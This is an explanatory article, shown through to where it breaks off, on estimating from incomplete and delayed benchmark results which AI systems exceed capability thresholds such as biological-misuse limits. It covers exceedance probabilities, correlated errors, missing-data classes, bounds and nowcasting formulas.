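# Estimating which AI systems exceed a capability threshold from incomplete and irregular evaluation results

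## What it means to estimate that a system exceeds a threshold

Researchers learn what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do mainly by testing it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a system's score is usually the share it gets right. Nobody runs every system on every benchmark, and developers publish results late, in part, or not at all. Governments and companies still want rules that depend on what a system can do, such as requiring stronger safeguards once it can give real help with a weapon. To apply such a rule, they have to estimate from the available results which systems have reached the level the rule specifies.

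A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer, a regulator or an analyst says something should change, such as the safeguards on a system or the decision to release it. For example, OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it when it can give meaningful help to a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits to not releasing such a model without matching safeguards. This wording dates from April 2025, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was revising the policy.

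Most interest is in the frontier, the most capable system or group of systems existing at a given date. Outsiders mostly see the public frontier, which includes only released systems, and the two can differ. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI gave up releasing the successor to its flagship model, Astra, in September 2026 after the successor did worse on safety tests. If the successor is more capable than the flagship, the frontier had moved ahead of the public frontier.

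### From words to a score

No benchmark directly measures "meaningful help to a novice", so evaluators have to choose a test whose score can stand in for that ability and decide what score counts as crossing the threshold. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests, chosen in advance, that suggest a model may have reached the capability threshold. It can also add slower work, such as expert probing or laboratory studies, and it makes its final determination by judging all the evidence together.

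Much of the difficulty lies in how thresholds are worded. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that industry thresholds often don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert, which can make a large difference to the outcome. Many frameworks also compare a new model with earlier AI models instead of with people working without AI, so each small increase can pass for acceptable progress. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids both problems by specifying a novice and using the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, but it doesn't define "meaningful" numerically.

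Whether a system is judged to exceed a threshold can depend on the measure used. In an Amazon experiment reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with limited technical training drafted plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had help from a language model and others had only ordinary internet search, and the experts who marked the plans did not know which were which. One criterion was whether the model's instructions matched those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, and by one metric, instructions of that standard appeared in every domain. Another was whether access to the model made the plans materially better, which the team confirmed only for radiological weapons. An analyst using the first criterion would therefore report crossings in domains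 where an analyst using the second would report none.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to link benchmark scores to thresholds explicitly. They express misuse thresholds as expected harm per year, which is the number of attempted attacks, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm done by a success. They use benchmark scores as proxies for ability and map them to the terms of that product. They complete the calculation for cyber attacks, but with illustrative parameter values of their own. It also relies on an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage (about $500 billion a year) with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biology, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any figure. The link between a score and a threshold is therefore an estimate with its own error, which in biology may well be much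 larger than the error in the score.

One could instead state the threshold as a number from the start. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text (lower is better). Mint's *Explained* reports his own reservations that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and that step-by-step reasoning adds greatly to what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Exame adds that OpenAI measured its published figures on a sample of its own internal code, so another developer's figures, measured on other text, would not be comparable. Such a numerical limit makes the crossing easy to define but leaves people unsure what a model past it can do.

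### Exceedance probability, false alarms and misses

Even when everyone agrees on the threshold score, a system's measured score is only evidence about its ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators routinely present an inference as a measurement, and that the inference depends on assumptions about what "capable" means and which influences on the score are noise. Question phrasing or model settings can systematically raise or lower a score. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a system's ability, because better prompting and tools may later bring out more.

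The answer should therefore be an exceedance probability, which is the probability, given the evidence, that a system's true capability lies above the threshold. People in other fields often ask this kind of question. *Bayesian questions with frequentist answers* (2023) uses the example of whether the lead in a water supply exceeds a safety guideline. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (2026) gives, for each American airport in its data, the probability that the true rate of runway incursions is above that of the median airport.

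A best estimate on one side of a threshold is not enough to conclude that the true value is on that side. *Uncertainty-aware damage identification in short-span bridges via physics-informed variational autoencoder* (2026) presents a method for finding damage in bridges. The best estimate for one healthy section fell on the damaged side of the limit, and the best estimate for one damaged section fell on the healthy side. Both estimates had wide margins of uncertainty, and the method classified both sections as "uncertain". A rule based only on the best estimates would have misclassified both.

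The probability that a system exceeds a threshold must also account for uncertainty about where the threshold belongs. Suppose that, on an invented scale, a system's estimated ability is 62, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the threshold is fixed at 65, the exceedance probability is about 23%. If the threshold is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 6 points, the probability rises to about 34%, even though the estimate of the system's ability hasn't changed. The airport study handles a similar problem by recalculating its median in every simulated version of the data, so its results include the uncertainty about the threshold.

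Anyone who acts on the probability has to classify the system as above or below the threshold, and can make two kinds of error. A false alarm classifies a system as above when it is really below, and a miss does the reverse. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) uses these two errors to frame the classification of many units around a threshold, and its method allows them to carry different weights. The weights determine the cut-off. If a miss does nine times the damage of a false alarm, flagging every system with an exceedance probability above 10% minimizes the expected damage. If a false alarm is nine times worse, the cut-off is 90%. The airport study flags at 90%, which may be reasonable for picking out airports with a high rate. Using that cut-off for safeguards against biological weapons would treat a needless precaution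 as nine times worse than failing to flag a dangerous system, which seems very hard to defend.

The number of correct verdicts doesn't show how serious the errors are. If 2 systems in 100 exceed the threshold, an analyst who classifies all 100 as below it is right 98 times but misses the two that matter. Jo and Wilson make the same point about algorithms that screen for a rare disease.

### Which systems, how many, and whether any

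People often confuse the questions of which systems exceed a threshold, how many do, and whether any does. A regulator who wants to impose duties on particular developers has to know which systems exceed it. Someone planning the staff of an inspectorate needs only the number. A government preparing its hospitals or its power grid needs to know whether any system exceeds the threshold, since the misuse of a single capable system may be enough to cause serious harm.

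The evidence may not settle which systems exceed the threshold, but we can use it to estimate the probability that each one does. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of systems above the threshold. The probability that at least one system exceeds it also depends on whether the errors in the estimates are correlated, so it can't be calculated from the individual probabilities alone.

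If five systems each have a 20% chance of exceeding a threshold, the expected number above it is 5 × 0.2 = 1. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are below is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one is above is about 67%. If the errors are fully shared, the five are either all above or all below, so the chance that at least one is above is 20%.

| How the errors relate | Expected number above | Chance that at least one is above | Chance that all five are above |
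|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 67% | 0.03% |
| Partly shared | 1 | 56% | 0.3% |
| Fully shared | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Exactly one is above, nobody knows which | 1 | 100% | 0% |

For the partly shared case, suppose the benchmarks are equally likely to understate or overstate every system's ability. Each system has a 35% chance of exceeding the threshold if they understate it and a 5% chance if they overstate it, which averages to 20%. The last row is an extreme case, but it would arise if an insider credibly said that one of the five systems had crossed the threshold. In general, the individual probabilities only give a range for the chance that at least one system exceeds the threshold, from the largest individual probability up to their sum, capped at 100%.

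In the example, each of the five systems is more likely to be below the threshold than above it, so a report that judged each system separately would list none as "above". If the errors are independent, a reader who concluded from this that no system had crossed the threshold would have a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

Shared errors are likely whenever all the scores come from the same benchmarks. A test of laboratory knowledge may be much easier than laboratory work, which would make every system that takes it look closer to the threshold than it is. If the answers have leaked onto the internet, several developers may have trained on them. The analyst also uses the same score to mark the threshold for every system. If that score should be 60 on the invented scale above and the analyst has set it at 65, it is wrong for all of them. Jo and Wilson note that the same people or the same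 process usually write all of a benchmark's questions, each in a single phrasing, so quirks of style do not average out over the test. They are discussing one model's score, but the problem is shared because every model is tested with the same phrasing.

The errors are rarely fully shared across systems. Systems react differently to the same wording, developers test with different tools, and chance affects each run separately, so real cases probably resemble the second row of the table more than the first or third. Adding questions to an existing benchmark mostly reduces the error due to chance. Reducing the shared error takes a different kind of evidence, such as an experiment with human participants.

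### The logistic curve and saturation

Scores are percentages, and equal steps in a percentage are not equal steps in ability. It helps to think in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't: a system that answers correctly 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. The usual assumption is that each step up in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Plotted as a percentage, this produces the logistic curve, an S-shape that is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top. As a formula,

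$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the question and $a$ the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%. With $a$ at about 1.1, each step triples the odds, and the chance goes from 50% to 75%, 90%, 96.4%, 98.8% and 99.6%.

The same percentage score can reflect different levels of ability on different tests. One AI model that Jo and Wilson examined was equally accurate on two sets of questions, but their statistical model estimated its ability to be higher on the harder set.

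The flattening becomes a serious problem at the top of the curve. Take a benchmark of 100 equally difficult questions. A system at the level of the questions scores about 50 and a system one step better scores about 75, which is a clear difference. Systems four and five steps above the questions would score 98.8 and 99.6 on average. That gap is less than one question, and luck alone moves such scores by about as much. A few mistakes in the answer key would blur it further. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. If the threshold lies between those two systems, a system that scores 99 could be on either side of it, and the exceedance probability depends almost entirely on what the analyst assumed before looking at the score. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the curve, where systems far too weak for the test all score close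 to zero.

### Kinds of evidence

Published scores show which systems have been tested, on what and when, and which results are missing. Researchers can use statistical methods that epidemiologists and others developed for late data to estimate how many systems have exceeded a threshold without yet being reported. Capability scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index combine scores from many benchmarks to rank systems, which helps identify the ones above the threshold. Researchers can check this ranking method by hiding known results and trying to recover them.

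Measurements by outside evaluators help establish whether others can reproduce a developer's result. Changing one test condition at a time shows how much of a score comes from the prompting, the tools or the computing budget. For systems with no published evaluations, the only evidence is indirect, such as the computing power used in training, and it can at best support a rough answer to whether any unseen system might exceed a threshold. Developers have the fullest data on their own systems, and their decisions are also evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, reports that the company had earlier thought Astra might reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity and concluded after further tests that the model did.

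## What the published record contains and what it leaves out

The score matrix is a table with a row for each AI system, a column for each benchmark, and a score wherever someone has published that system's result on that benchmark. Most of the cells are empty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores covering 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, so about 19% of the 6,802 cells were filled, and the average system had scores on about 7 benchmarks.

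Even the 19% figure overstates how complete the record is, because it excludes every system with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Excluding them makes sense for the study's purpose, since a system with one or two scores does little to connect the benchmarks to each other. But the excluded rows are almost entirely blank. If there were as many excluded rows as kept ones, with two scores each, including them would lower the share of filled cells from 19% to 12%.

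Ho and colleagues took their data from a collection maintained by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The collection has grown since. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives 59 benchmarks and 264 systems, which make a table of 15,576 cells. Keeping 19% of the cells filled would take about 3,000 scores, but Epoch's entry rule of four scores per system guarantees only 1,056, or 7%. The share filled also depends on what counts as a row. Many models now run at several levels of effort, which control how long they reason before answering, and Epoch merges these into one row. A larger table from 2026 that gave each level its own row, and added groups of human test-takers, was only about 6% full.

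The percentage of system-benchmark pairs with a score can fall even as new scores are added. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI began tracking nine more benchmarks in June 2026 and another 13 by July 8, and that seven of the latest feed into its capability index. Suppose a table of 250 systems and 50 benchmarks is 20% full. Adding seven benchmarks, each with scores for ten recent systems, would add 70 scores but lower the filled share to 18%.

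Many of the missing results don't matter, because the test would be far too easy or far too hard for the system. Ho and colleagues give the examples of OpenAI's o1 and o3 on WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, and GPT-2, a 2019 model, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The missing results that matter most are those of recent systems on tests hard enough to tell them apart.

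### Overlap between benchmarks

To compare two systems that took different tests, an analyst needs other systems that took both. The table in Ho and colleagues covers 179 systems and is 19.5% full. If its scores were scattered at random, two benchmarks would share about seven systems on average (179 × 0.195²). If the table were only 6% full, they would share fewer than one.

Real scores cluster by date, so two benchmarks may share dozens of systems if they are from the same year but none if they are from different years. Ho and colleagues had this problem when they compared their benchmarks with the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For 20 of the 38 benchmarks, fewer than five of the systems with scores also had a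 time horizon.

Epoch AI ran into the same shortage when it checked whether benchmarks rank systems in the same order. It kept only a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five systems in common, which left 15. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, two unrelated benchmarks with only five systems in common would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time by chance.

Which systems are included also affects how closely tests agree. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ more from those of other tests. Epoch warns that this kind of selection biases its correlations.

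### Who supplies the scores

Epoch runs 13 of its 59 benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from leaderboards that other groups maintain, and takes scores for the other 14 from developers' own reports. Most of those 14 are old tests, such as HellaSwag and MMLU, that have long been too easy for the best systems. The 14 also include Cybench, a test of hacking skill that is more relevant to misuse. Only one other benchmark on the list, ExploitBench, is plainly about hacking, and none mentions biological or chemical weapons in its name. Someone asking about OpenAI's biological threshold would have to infer an answer from tests of general science, such as the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond, or look outside Epoch's table.

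Evaluators also test some systems more thoroughly than others. In a discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI says it tends to test frontier models first, so its coverage of smaller ones is spottier. That is a sensible use of a limited budget for finding out whether any system has passed a threshold, but it is much less helpful for counting how many have. Once the best systems are past a given level, the next to reach it will often be smaller or cheaper models, which have the fewest recorded results.

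Two published scores on the same benchmark may come from rather different conditions. When a model has results from several settings, Epoch keeps the highest, because it wants to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Ho and colleagues add that outside leaderboards generally don't run every model with the same scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps.

### Why cells are empty

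Some results are missing because nobody has run the test. In June 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model. Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want its private questions stored. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, reports that the foundation would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Because the foundation's reason was unrelated to how well Fable 5 was likely to score, the gap leaves less information for an estimate but doesn't bias it in either direction.

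In other cases a developer has run the tests, but outsiders haven't seen the scores. For example, outsiders have the description "worse on safety tests" for the successor to Astra that OpenAI shelved in September 2026, but no score that an analyst could enter in a table.

Results can also be missing because testers lack access to a model. Claude Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but lacks the strict safeguards against biological and cyber misuse. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic made it available only to a small number of trusted organisations, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* concludes that independent testers could not evaluate it. Anthropic had deemed an earlier model, Mythos Preview, too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, and it kept Mythos 5 restricted for similar reasons. Statisticians call such data missing not at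 random, because whether a result is missing depends on what it would have been.

A benchmark may also go out of use before a system appears. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI replaced FrontierMath with a second version after an audit addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The rankings barely changed, but Epoch found that scores on the new version were higher across the board, so an analyst can't treat an old score as a new one. Epoch keeps the old version in its index as a separate benchmark and rescales the scores to allow for the errors. For example, if 43% of the questions were unanswerable, the best possible score would be 57%, and a score of 40% would count as 70%. There is little reason to test a model released in September 2026 on the old version, and if it were tested on both, Epoch would use only the new score.

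Results can also appear long after a system is released. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench on July 1, 2026, a benchmark in which AI systems play a complicated card-based game many times and try to improve. Epoch tested GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. GPT-5 could not have had an EBR-bench score for most of its first year because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

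A dash in a published results table may mean that nobody ran the test, that the result wasn't comparable, or that someone has a number and chose not to publish it. Readers usually can't tell which. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has five columns of results, one of which has dashes for a robotics simulation, the Remote Labor Index and Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. An analyst who fills such a gap with an average score is guessing why the score is missing as well as how the system would perform.

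### The interruption in testing Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had early access and published a result the same day in *Claude Fable 5* (2026). On June 12, Epoch reported that Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers of the new FrontierMath and 88% on the fourth and hardest tier, the top score on both leaderboards.

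At 5:21 that afternoon, Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the restrictions ended on June 30 and the model returned on July 1.

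Evaluators who relied on ordinary customer access had three days with Fable 5 before a 19-day wait. A group that needed a week to set up and run its tests could not have finished before July, more than three weeks after the release.

The interruption's effect on any particular result is harder to determine. Epoch published EBR-bench on the day Fable 5 came back, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the main systems and no score for Fable 5. Epoch doesn't give a reason, and it doesn't mention a halt in testing in its newsletters of June 12 and July 8. The suspension could explain the missing score, since each system plays 30 times in the full version of the test. The cost could also explain it, as could a decision to settle the list of systems before Fable 5 came out.

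Epoch saw very little evidence that AI systems learn from repeated play, but the models it tested did not include the leader on its own mathematics tests. Whatever the reason for that model's absence, the finding does not establish an upper limit on what the best public models could do that July.

### How long results take

The reporting delay is the time from a system's release to the publication of a result. For a few closely watched systems it is short, at least for some tests. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, as 9to5Mac reported in *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026), and Artificial Analysis (2026) had results for it that day. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation published a score for Astra the same day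 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra's place on the Epoch Capabilities Index appears in a note dated September 16, 13 days after the rollout began, which is listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

| System | Release in 2026 | Outside result | Published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | Artificial Analysis, professional work tasks | June 9 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | Epoch AI, FrontierMath | June 12 | 3 |
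| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | Artificial Analysis, factual knowledge | September 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | ARC Prize Foundation, abstract reasoning | September 3 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Epoch AI, capability index | September 16 | 13 at most |

A delay of zero usually means that the developer gave the evaluator early access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The developer can therefore influence which outside results are published first, even when it has no say in the scores. The terms of access also matter. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to test Fable 5, but three months later it tested Astra in time for that model's launch.

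These are three of the year's most prominent systems, from two developers, so we should not expect a small model from a little-known company to be evaluated as quickly. The table also omits systems still waiting for a result. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Mythos 5 had been available to its trusted users since June 9 and still had no independent evaluation. An average delay calculated only from published results leaves out all such cases and is therefore too short.

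Early scores also don't always give a usable estimate. Epoch AI's index excludes any system with fewer than four scores, however good those scores are. Its *FAQ* gives stability and fairness as the reasons for this minimum.

### Selective reporting

Epoch accepts that developers may publish the evaluations that make a model look better, and that relying on those alone could bias its estimates. As a rough example, suppose a developer tests a system on ten benchmarks, and its results, put on a common scale, scatter around its true level with a standard deviation of 5 points because it is better at some things than at others. If the developer publishes the five best results and withholds the rest, the published results will average about 3.7 points above the true level, even if each one is accurate.

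To counter this bias, Epoch runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which publish a score whether or not it is favorable to the developer. Adding five such scores to the developer's five would reduce the bias but still leave a simple average about 1.8 points too high. The effect on current frontier systems is probably smaller, since Epoch relies on developers mostly for old benchmarks. It could be larger for Cybench, and larger still for an analyst who uses only the documents that developers publish with their models.

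An evaluator with no stake in the results can similarly overstate a model's score. Suppose a model performs equally well at five effort levels, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five scores will then be about 2.3 points above the model's true score on average. Epoch keeps the highest result, which is probably still better than averaging over settings, because an average would understate a model whose highest effort level really is better. But a model tested at many settings has more chances at a lucky score than a model tested at one.

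Developers can also train their models with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch says it may overestimate some models' capabilities for this reason. Independent testing doesn't help much, because an outside evaluator who runs a benchmark that the developer has optimised for will get the same inflated score.

### The effect on the apparent frontier

Selective publication, best-of-several scores and training for the test all make systems look more capable than they are. Late results, restricted access and unreleased models make the frontier look lower than it is, because they leave strong systems out of the record. The two kinds of error mostly affect different systems, so they can't be relied on to cancel out. Suppose the best public system has a true level of 100 and a published level of 103, while an unreleased system stands at 108. An analyst who relies on the published level overstates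 the public frontier by 3 points and understates the real one by 5. Correcting the published level for selective reporting would remove the first error but increase the second to 8 points.

Missing results can also change which system appears to lead. In September 2026 Epoch's general index put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On a version of the index built from software engineering tests, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. An analyst with only the software results would have named a different leader from one with the whole table. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index while being very capable in its own field. Such a model might be the main concern for a threshold about one kind of misuse.

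Developers and governments often restrict a system because of the same capability that a threshold describes. The US directive concerned national security, Anthropic held back Mythos 5, and *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6. Even for a publicly released system, the relevant results may be missing. When Vals AI, another independent tester, ran Fable 5, the model's safeguards blocked nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 ranked first on most of Vals AI's benchmarks, but outsiders could learn almost nothing about its underlying ability in the two fields that the misuse thresholds cover.

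## Statistical theory for estimating the present from partial reports

An analyst has to assume something about each score missing from the matrix. The system might resemble those with scores, it might differ from them in a way that explains why nobody tested it, or its result might just be late. Statisticians have studied such gaps for decades, mostly in medical trials, insurance claims, epidemics and economic figures. Their methods help an analyst tell which part of an estimate comes from the scores and which part comes from the assumption.

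### Why the reason for a gap matters

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) shows when an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to be missing. Statisticians now sort missing data into three classes that grew out of this work. For one system on one benchmark, let $Y$ be the score, let $X$ be everything the analyst can see about the system, such as its developer and its scores on other benchmarks, and let $R = 1$ if the score is public.

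| Class | What the chance of publication depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing: $P(R=1 \mid X, Y)$ is constant | An evaluator can afford to test half the systems and draws lots |
| Missing at random | Only what the analyst can see: $P(R=1 \mid X, Y) = P(R=1 \mid X)$ | An evaluator starts with the systems that have the highest general scores |
| Missing not at random | The score itself, even after allowing for $X$ | A developer runs the test, dislikes the result and withholds it |

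Few AI evaluation results are missing completely at random. The ARC Prize Foundation's missing score for Claude Fable 5 comes close, because the foundation objected to Anthropic's data retention and not to the likely result. But the same objection would exclude any other Anthropic model with the same data retention terms, and not rival models, so an analyst dealing with many such gaps would need to account for who developed each model.

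Despite the name, data can be "missing at random" even when the gaps follow a strong pattern, as long as the analyst can see what drives it. For example, 20 systems have high general scores and 20 have low ones. Evaluators run a new hacking test on 16 of the strong systems, of which 12 exceed the threshold, and on 4 of the weak ones, of which 1 does. The raw share is 13 out of 20, or 65%, which is too high because evaluators favoured strong systems. The analyst corrects for this by applying each group's rate to all 20 of its systems, and estimates that 15 strong systems (75%) and 5 weak ones (25%) exceed the threshold, or 50% of all 40.

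That correction counts three of the four untested strong systems as above the threshold. The right number may be four if their developers restricted them because they are dangerously good at hacking, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or zero if the developers were hiding disappointing results. The published scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on those scores alone can determine which number is right.

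Rubin's conditions depend on the kind of inference. Analysts who use Bayesian methods or fit a model by its likelihood (how probable the model makes the observed scores) can ignore the process that caused the gaps if the scores are missing at random and the quantities that govern the gaps are separate from those that govern capability. Analysts who judge an estimate by how it would vary over repeated samples also need the pattern of gaps not to depend on the observed values, a condition Rubin called "observed at random". An evaluator who starts with the high scorers violates this condition, which is why the raw 65% fails here, although the grouped estimate can still be right.

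Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, argue that statisticians have used the term inconsistently. Some apply it only to the pattern of missing data that occurred, while others apply it to every pattern that could have occurred. An analyst who treats benchmark scores as "missing at random" should therefore state who decided what to test and why.

### Bounds on the share above the threshold

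The economist Charles Manski is known for asking what data establish before anyone adds an assumption about the missing part. Suppose evaluators have tested six of ten systems and found that three exceed the threshold. The share of all ten that exceed it is between 30%, if none of the four untested systems does, and 70%, if all four do. To report a single figure of 50%, the analyst has to assume that the untested systems exceed the threshold at the same rate as the tested ones.

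As a formula, the share is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times u$$

where 0.6 is the proportion tested, 0.5 the rate among those tested, 0.4 the proportion untested and $u$ the unknown rate among them, anywhere from 0 to 1. The width of the range always equals the proportion untested. Testing 60 systems out of 100 would leave it at 40 points, whereas a confidence interval, which describes the luck of the sample, would shrink.

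The bounds can be nearly useless for a real score matrix. In Ho and colleagues' table, the average benchmark had scores for about a fifth of the systems, which leaves a range about 80 percentage points wide. An analyst can narrow the range by filling in results that nobody doubts, but it would still be wide because of the recent systems.

Assumptions weaker than full resemblance can also narrow the range. An analyst might believe that developers mostly restrict systems because they are capable, so that untested systems are at least as likely to exceed the threshold as tested ones. Then $u$ is at least 0.5 and the share lies between 50% and 70%. An analyst who thinks that developers mostly hide poor results would get 30% to 50%. Either belief narrows the range by 20 points, as much as testing two more systems would, and a reader who rejects the belief can use the wider range.

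The bounds rely on the strong assumption that every test verdict is correct. If a test gives only a lower bound on ability, as OpenAI assumes, the three systems that fell short might still exceed the threshold, and the range becomes 30% to 100%.

One confirmed case is enough to show that at least one system exceeds the threshold. If all six tested systems had fallen short, the share of systems exceeding it could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, so we would not know whether any system does.

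### Correcting a recent count for late reports

Some missing results will arrive if the analyst waits. Nowcasting means estimating the present state of something from late or partial data. Insurers needed it early, because accidents happen before customers report them. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens, 2025) explains that an insurer must set money aside for claims "incurred but not reported", and must separately track claims that it knows of but has not settled. Analysts of AI systems face both situations, since a system may be above the threshold before anyone has published a result, or a developer may have said that it cannot rule out a crossing and still be testing.

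Epidemiologists adopted the method for AIDS in the 1980s and later for fast outbreaks. *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, by Höhle and an der Heiden, studied hospital admissions for a severe kidney complication of food poisoning. Each report went from the hospital to the local health department, then to the state, then to the national institute. On any given day, the latest admissions seemed to be falling, partly because some reports had not yet reached the national institute.

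They set out a formula that Lawless published in 1994. Call a system's exceeding the threshold a crossing, and group systems into cohorts by release date. Then for each cohort

$$\text{estimated crossings} = \frac{\text{crossings known so far}}{\text{share normally known by that age}}$$

In an invented case, three cohorts are one, three and six months old.

| Age of cohort | Known crossings | Share normally known by that age | Estimated crossings | Still to come |
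|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 20% | 5 | 4 |
| 3 months | 3 | 60% | 5 | 2 |
| 6 months | 9 | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| All | 13 | | 20 | 7 |

After correction, the two newer cohorts each have half as many crossings as the oldest. The raw counts of 9, 3 and 1 make the number of dangerous systems appear to fall much more steeply.

More than half of the correction comes from the youngest cohort, where it is least reliable. Each known crossing there counts as five. If the cohort really contains five crossings and each has a 20% chance of being known after a month, there is a 33% chance that none is known and the estimate is 0, a 41% chance that one is known and the estimate is 5, and a 26% chance that two or more are known and the estimate is 10 or more.

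### Where the percentages come from

The analyst has to learn the shares from past reports, and the obvious method is wrong. Here is another invented record, as it stands at the end of the third quarter, for a lower threshold that many systems cross.

| Systems released in | Crossings known in the same quarter | Known one quarter later | Known two quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 2 | 4 | 4 |
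| Second quarter | 4 | 8 | not yet observable |
| Third quarter | 5 | not yet observable | not yet observable |

Epidemiologists call this a reporting triangle. Of the 27 known crossings, 11 (41%) became known in the quarter of release. This figure overstates the share normally reported that quickly, because slow reports on third-quarter releases have not had time to arrive.

Lawless's method avoids the error by working back from the longest delay and, for each delay, using only the cohorts old enough to show it. In the first quarter's cohort, 4 of 10 crossings took two quarters to become known, so 60% are normally known within one quarter. In the first two cohorts, 18 crossings became known within one quarter, 6 of them at once, so the share known at once is a third of 60%, or 20%.

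In symbols, let $g(d)$ be the chance that a delay is exactly $d$, given that it is no longer than $d$. The share known by age $d$ is then

$$F(d) = \prod_{i=d+1}^{D} \bigl(1 - g(i)\bigr)$$

where $D$ is the longest delay allowed. In the example $g(2) = 4/10$ and $g(1) = 12/18$, so $F(0) = 0.6 \times 1/3 = 0.2$. The estimate for the third quarter is $5 / 0.2 = 25$ crossings. The careless share of 41% would have given 12.

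### When the recent count is zero

If the one-month cohort in the first example had no known crossings, the formula would give $0 / 0.2 = 0$. Höhle and an der Heiden note that Lawless's procedure returns zero in this case. An analyst would report that nothing in the cohort had crossed, although a cohort with five crossings would have no known crossings a third of the time. If no past report came so early, the estimated share is also zero, and the formula divides by zero.

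A Bayesian prior repairs this by adding what the analyst believed about the cohort before seeing any reports from it. Höhle and an der Heiden build the estimate in layers:

$$\lambda \sim \text{Gamma}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad N \mid \lambda \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda), \qquad n \mid N \sim \text{Binomial}(N, q)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the expected number of crossings, with a prior average of $\alpha\beta$. $N$ is the actual number, $n$ the number known so far and $q$ the share normally known by that age. With $q$ fixed, the estimate works out as

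$$E[N \mid n] = n + (1-q)\,\frac{\alpha + n}{q + 1/\beta}$$

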